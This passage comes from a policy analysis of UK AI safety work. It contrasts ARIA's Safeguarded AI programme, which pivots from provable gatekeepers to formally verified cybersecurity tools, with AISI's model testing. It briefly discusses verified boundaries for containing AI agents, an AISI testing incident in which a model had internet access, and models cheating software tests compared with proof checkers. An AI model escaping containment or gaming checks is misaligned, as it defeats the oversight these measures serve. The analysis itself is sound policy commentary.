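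Kanishka Narayan gave a fuller account in the Commons on 20 May 2026, when an MP asked how the government was ensuring that AI is developed responsibly. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that he listed AISI, a wider "AI assurance sector" of organisations that check AI systems, and regulation at the point where people use AI. He did not include ARIA, although his department, DSIT, still sponsored it.

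By September the minister, Kanishka Narayan, was saying that testing was not enough. Asked in an interview about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, he replied that the risks had grown and that countries needed to build up their defences, according to Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. The headline of the original interview, by Ahmed (2026), carries the same message: *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. Narayan might have brought up guarantees here if he had them in mind, but his answer to the limits of testing was to protect against AI systems that may turn out to be dangerous, rather than to prove in advance that they are not.

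Narayan developed this argument on 12 October at Imperial College London. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he compared the task to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that Britain needs expert institutions as well as laws, and called AISI "a brilliant part of the British state". The comparison is only partly right, because AISI, unlike a factory inspector, cannot demand entry.

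Narayan also promised AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards. AISI published guidance that day on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Narayan warned that a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable" (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*).

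The Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) opens with four government measures: using frontier AI to strengthen cyber defences, considering stronger legal protections, preparing for serious incidents involving AI agents, and having AISI evaluate the latest models. None of these involves formal verification. Two pilots had already helped to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems.

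Less than a fortnight later came the money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out four items under "AI Security":

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AISI, for testing, research and technical standards | £120 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, to find cyber weaknesses | £70 million |
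| National Cyber Shield, to defend against cyber-attacks | £60 million |

The list totals £415 million and includes nothing for ARIA. AISI's share is about twice the entire budget of Safeguarded AI and nearly twice what DSIT allocated to AISI for 2025/26. The list gives no period for the new money, so it may be spread over several years.

### "AI verification" is not formal verification

The October press release contains the word "verification", which could mislead a reader who knows about Safeguarded AI. The Cabinet Office said that the "emerging field of AI verification" helps check claims about how AI systems have been "developed, tested and assessed", and promised details of government support in the coming months.

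AI verification would establish whether a company's claims are true, such as that it stopped a training run or that outside experts tested its model before release. Confirming that the tests took place would not show that the model is safe, since the experts may have found serious problems. Formal verification concerns the system itself rather than claims about it. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, formal verification could not yet give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

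The government's phrase is closer to the language of arms control. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton argues that Britain should develop tools that let countries check one another's compliance with AI agreements, as inspectors did for nuclear weapons. He proposes starting this work in AISI. Engineers might one day use formal verification to make such tools trustworthy, but someone can support AI verification without supporting ARIA's approach.

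### Separate policies or one portfolio?

Ministers may have built their policy on testing and left work on guarantees to an independent funder. Or they may have seen the two as parts of one portfolio, with AISI dealing with today's models while ARIA looked for something better.

Some evidence suggests that the government treated tests and guarantees as a portfolio. McLean's roundtable wanted both tests and new designs, and she sat on ARIA's board. DSIT funded both ARIA and AISI, and Dalrymple advised on a report that AISI's secretariat worked on. With ARIA already working on guarantees, the government could reasonably concentrate its own efforts on tests.

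But in a planned portfolio, someone has to compare the parts and decide how much to spend on each. Ministers could not do that for Safeguarded AI, because ARIA chose its own programmes. ARIA's independence still left Donelan free to mention the new £59 million safety programme in Seoul, and Narayan free to include it in his answer to the Commons.

Their silence is weaker evidence in some cases than in others. A Budget announcement naturally focuses on new money, and ARIA already had its funding. ARIA had also dropped the gatekeeper by October 2026, so a minister had less to point to. Narayan's answer in May is harder to explain, because the question was about everything the government was doing and his department sponsored both bodies. But it was a short oral answer, and he may have picked the examples he knew best.

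The first reading fits the record better. Britain ended up with two complementary lines of research, but this seems to have happened because ARIA was free to choose its own programmes, not because ministers decided to pursue both. A spending paper in which officials weighed Safeguarded AI against AISI would be good reason to reconsider.

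## Why did the programme change, and how does it now fit beside AISI?

ARIA says it changed Safeguarded AI because frontier models improved faster than it had expected, so it no longer saw much point in paying a team to develop specialised ones, and because international agreement on gatekeepers came to look less likely. The programme now builds tools for writing checkable proofs and tries them out on cybersecurity. It originally sought guarantees about AI systems themselves, but much of its new money goes into protecting other software from attackers who use AI. This brings it closer to AISI's subject, and ARIA and AISI now each fund some of the work people usually associate with the other.

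### From the cancelled award to version 2

The gatekeeper needed AI that could help write world models and find proofs. ARIA planned to give one non-profit organisation £18 million to develop this AI. ARIA says it first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select none of the applications. He expected that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities he needed. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive at the time agreed during a call, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple. He said that each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, and that measurements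 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, showed the same trend.

Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the second round of its applications work, which would have used AI in physical infrastructure. Nine teams had started on the first round, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), and ARIA let them finish. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, works on medicine supply. It has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for AI, which is useful groundwork but still some way from a guarantee.

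ARIA published version 2 of the thesis in May 2026, along with a call for cybersecurity proposals.

The evidence since November 2025 supports Dalrymple's forecast about proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, but only 27% in Lean. In November 2026 Alpöge used Claude to produce the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes a team that used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very common compression library, in Lean and to prove that decompressing a file always returns the original data. An £18 million project to develop these abilities would probably have been out of date before it finished. There is less evidence that frontier models can do the cancelled team's other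 task, helping experts to model their own fields.

### Why ARIA gave up on the gatekeeper

Faster progress explains the cancelled award, but ARIA gave up on gatekeepers for a political reason. Faster progress would not explain that decision, because a gatekeeper becomes easier to build if ordinary models can write proofs. In version 2, ARIA states that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", and that it will therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

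Consensus mattered because ARIA had hoped to build a working system and, through its demonstrations, help establish a shared rule that powerful AI should be deployed only through a gatekeeper. Without such a rule, a developer that adopts a gatekeeper accepts costs and delays that its competitors avoid.

ARIA offers no evidence in version 2 that consensus became less likely, and Dalrymple did not raise the point in the November interview. The claim is still plausible, because the agreements reached at Bletchley and Seoul did not mention proof, so there was little consensus on it to begin with.

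When ARIA dropped the second round of applications, it added that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can serve both good and harmful ends. For instance, a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair those flaws or exploit them.

The gatekeeper plan depended on this hypothesis. If the most capable models had stayed off the open market because they were too dangerous, an electricity company that wanted their help would have had a good reason to accept it through a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper would have supplied a controller with a proof of safety for one stated job. ARIA contrasted this kind of access with the general-purpose chat interface, through which a customer can ask for almost anything.

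If anyone can use the models, that reason no longer applies. The electricity company can use them directly, and so can somebody who wants to attack the company, so a gatekeeper restrains only the people who agree to use it.

ARIA does not specify whether "openly available" models are on general sale or free to download. Free downloads would damage the plan more, because there would be no provider to impose a gatekeeper between the user and the model. For models on general sale, "falsifying" is a little strong, since developers add safeguards that block some dangerous requests, though without guarantees.

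### The proof tools

Tooling received the £18 million on top of its earlier budget, and ARIA had committed all its funds by May 2026. The goal is an open-source toolkit with which a small group of people can direct a large number of AI agents as they write proofs. Today's proof software was made for human users. ARIA wants something closer to a shared database, which would work roughly like this:

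1. Many agents search for proofs in parallel, each on its own copy of the database.
2. An agent that wants to store a theorem has to supply a proof. The database checks it before accepting the entry, so everything stored as a theorem is true, provided that the checker and its axioms are sound.
3. The database merges the agents' work. If two contributions conflict, it reports which requirement they violate. Dead ends stay on record.
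4. People review the specifications and assumptions, helped by software that looks for counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

In its most ambitious description, ARIA compares this to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, the basis for the database language SQL.

The toolkit also needs new mathematics, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the teams working on it. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads a project on "supermartingale certificates". The danger score B in the earlier grid example is one, because it never rises on average. The project applies these certificates to temporal logic, a notation for requirements about what happens over time, such as "after any fault, the frequency returns to normal". Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford works on formal certification of AI agents, which is close to the programme's original aim.

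### The cybersecurity projects

Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall, a program that controls which network traffic gets through. He pointed out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to rely on dedicated wires but now send data over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

The May 2026 call was broader. ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which would build and verify security software, and one "red team", which would attack it. It has since committed £22 million to eight projects and is still accepting proposals for more blue teams.

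Each blue team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and then the red team, which can watch the whole process, spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

The schedule assumes that AI makes verification far faster. People took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, or about 340 lines per person per year. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. ARIA expects a typical blue team to have two to four people. At the seL4 rate, four people would verify about 1,700 lines in 15 months, the longest a project can last. ARIA expects teams to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, or up to £1.6 million over eight cycles, from an award of roughly £2.5–3.5 million.

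ARIA gives two examples of what the eight projects cover: containing AI agents, and protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

To contain an agent, engineers have to verify the boundary around it, the software that controls which files, memory and network connections the agent can reach. They have to prove isolation, which means that whatever the agent does, it cannot read or change anything outside the boundary except through channels its operators have opened.

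The seL4 kernel is an example of software with a finished proof of this kind. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that specialises in verifying seL4, completed the kernel's security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. It had already proved that the code meets its specification and that the kernel protects the integrity of data. The last step was to prove confidentiality, meaning that a program running on the kernel cannot learn information without authorisation. The National Cyber Security Centre supported this work, so ARIA is not the only British public body that backs formal verification.

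Isolation would not have prevented the July 2026 accident in AISI's own testing, because AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and even a flawless boundary would have let the permitted traffic through. ARIA's claims for formal methods do not cover misconfigured systems.

The Android work concerns code already in use, where a proof about the source code may not be enough. ARIA notes in the call that a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a chip, can introduce a vulnerability that the source code did not contain. The chip may have weaknesses too. ARIA therefore wants to extend proofs down through these layers, but many of them still lack a precise mathematical description of correct behaviour. Chip makers typically describe their instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, and some ambiguities are discovered only when two products behave differently.

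ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026, so the first red-team attacks would come in mid-October. It is too early to judge the work by its results.

### What HACMS showed

ARIA's main evidence that verified software can withstand real attackers is HACMS, the DARPA programme behind the quadcopter that Dalrymple mentioned in 2024. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, once led the programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Researchers built flight-control software from formally verified components, including seL4, and used it in vehicles as large as a crewed helicopter. Ammann writes in SoTA Letters that expert red teams could not break the software.

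The red-team exercises were themselves tests. The proofs established that the components met their specifications, but researchers had to let skilled people attack the components to find out whether the specifications covered the attacks such people would attempt. Ammann accepts that a proof is "only as strong as the specification it checks against". This is why ARIA set aside £2–3 million for a red team.

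Verification still took a lot of work after HACMS, and formal methods have remained a tool for specialists. HACMS is also weak evidence about verifying AI, because an operating-system kernel follows rules that programmers wrote, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from training.

### Where ARIA and AISI overlap

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems behave as their designers intend. ARIA backs it alongside UKRI, Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several research funders. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at more than £15 million but did not give ARIA's share. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

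Ammann said ARIA was particularly excited about work towards "mathematically rigorous understanding and assurances for advanced AI systems", which would complement Safeguarded AI. The project's advisory board includes Bengio, whom ARIA had appointed scientific director of Safeguarded AI the year before. It also includes Shafi Goldwasser, another computer scientist who has won the Turing Award and a co-author of *Models that prove their own correctness*, which ARIA recommends as further reading in version 2. AISI made the announcement before any funding was awarded, so it shows what research AISI wanted, not what it went on to fund.

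AISI therefore supports theoretical research as well as testing, and ARIA pays a red team to test what its researchers have proved. The two differ more clearly in what they study. AISI studies AI models, including what they can do and whether they behave as intended, while ARIA now mainly verifies the things that models write or might attack.

Safeguarded AI and AISI's work overlap in cybersecurity. ARIA justified its call partly by noting that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. AISI's Zero Energy results measure the same threat from the attacker's side. The two organisations could install ARIA's verified components in one of AISI's cyber ranges and test whether the models can still break in.

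ARIA also has reason to care about AISI's alignment work. The gatekeeper appealed partly because it would let people use an AI system they did not trust. In version 2, ARIA still wants to avoid blind trust, but accepts that the benefit it gets from AI depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". It is monitoring whether it can assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

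The checker will still reject a false proof, whichever model wrote it. But ARIA also wants AI to help people write specifications and world models. Human reviewers have to catch any dangerous gap in these, while the agents produce work far faster than the reviewers are used to.

### Adaptation or retreat?

ARIA has a strong case for cancelling the award and a reasonable one for moving to cybersecurity. Ammann argues that AI helps attackers and defenders find bugs about equally well, but defenders must then install a fix without interrupting the systems they run. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. Dalrymple adds that software projects show results sooner than physical ones, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) puts the government's extra money for AI cyber defence at £130 million.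 That money will go to finding weaknesses and defending against attacks, so ARIA's attempt to prove weaknesses absent adds something different.

Others in the field have moved the same way. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), which grew out of the guaranteed safe AI movement, announced a "pivot to be more directly and explicitly about AI security".

Published criticism of ARIA's decision is hard to find, but ARIA's own documents contain much of the case against it. ARIA originally promised guarantees for AI like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Verifying a firewall provides a guarantee only about the firewall, and does not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen or from misusing access its owner has given it.

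Even within cybersecurity, proofs could prevent only some kinds of attack, which ARIA estimates account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyber-attacks. The rest comes from methods such as phishing, where the attacker deceives a person, and compromised suppliers.

The tools could also speed up the progress that upset the original plan. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train new models on the toolkit. He calls this a "win-win", because models that are better at proving things with the tools would make the tools more valuable. He also argues that a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than an ordinary software test. He may be right on both points, but a public safety programme would then be helping companies build more capable models, and ARIA has no control over how they use them.

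ARIA has not ruled out a return to physical systems. Version 2 lists power grids and medical devices among its later targets and raises the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to end that year, which would leave little time to build and test anything.

The names also reflect the change of emphasis. Safeguarded AI used to belong to an ARIA opportunity space called "Mathematics for Safe AI" and now belongs to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". AISI had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

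Cancelling the £18 million award was a sensible response to changed circumstances. Giving up on the gatekeeper was a retreat from the original safety aim, but probably justified, because the plan needed an international rule that a £59 million research programme could not bring about. Dropping the second round of physical applications is the most debatable decision. A verified controller could have saved a grid operator money without any international agreement, as ARIA argued in 2024. Faster AI progress did not make such a controller less useful, but ARIA chose to spend the money on a problem it considered more urgent.
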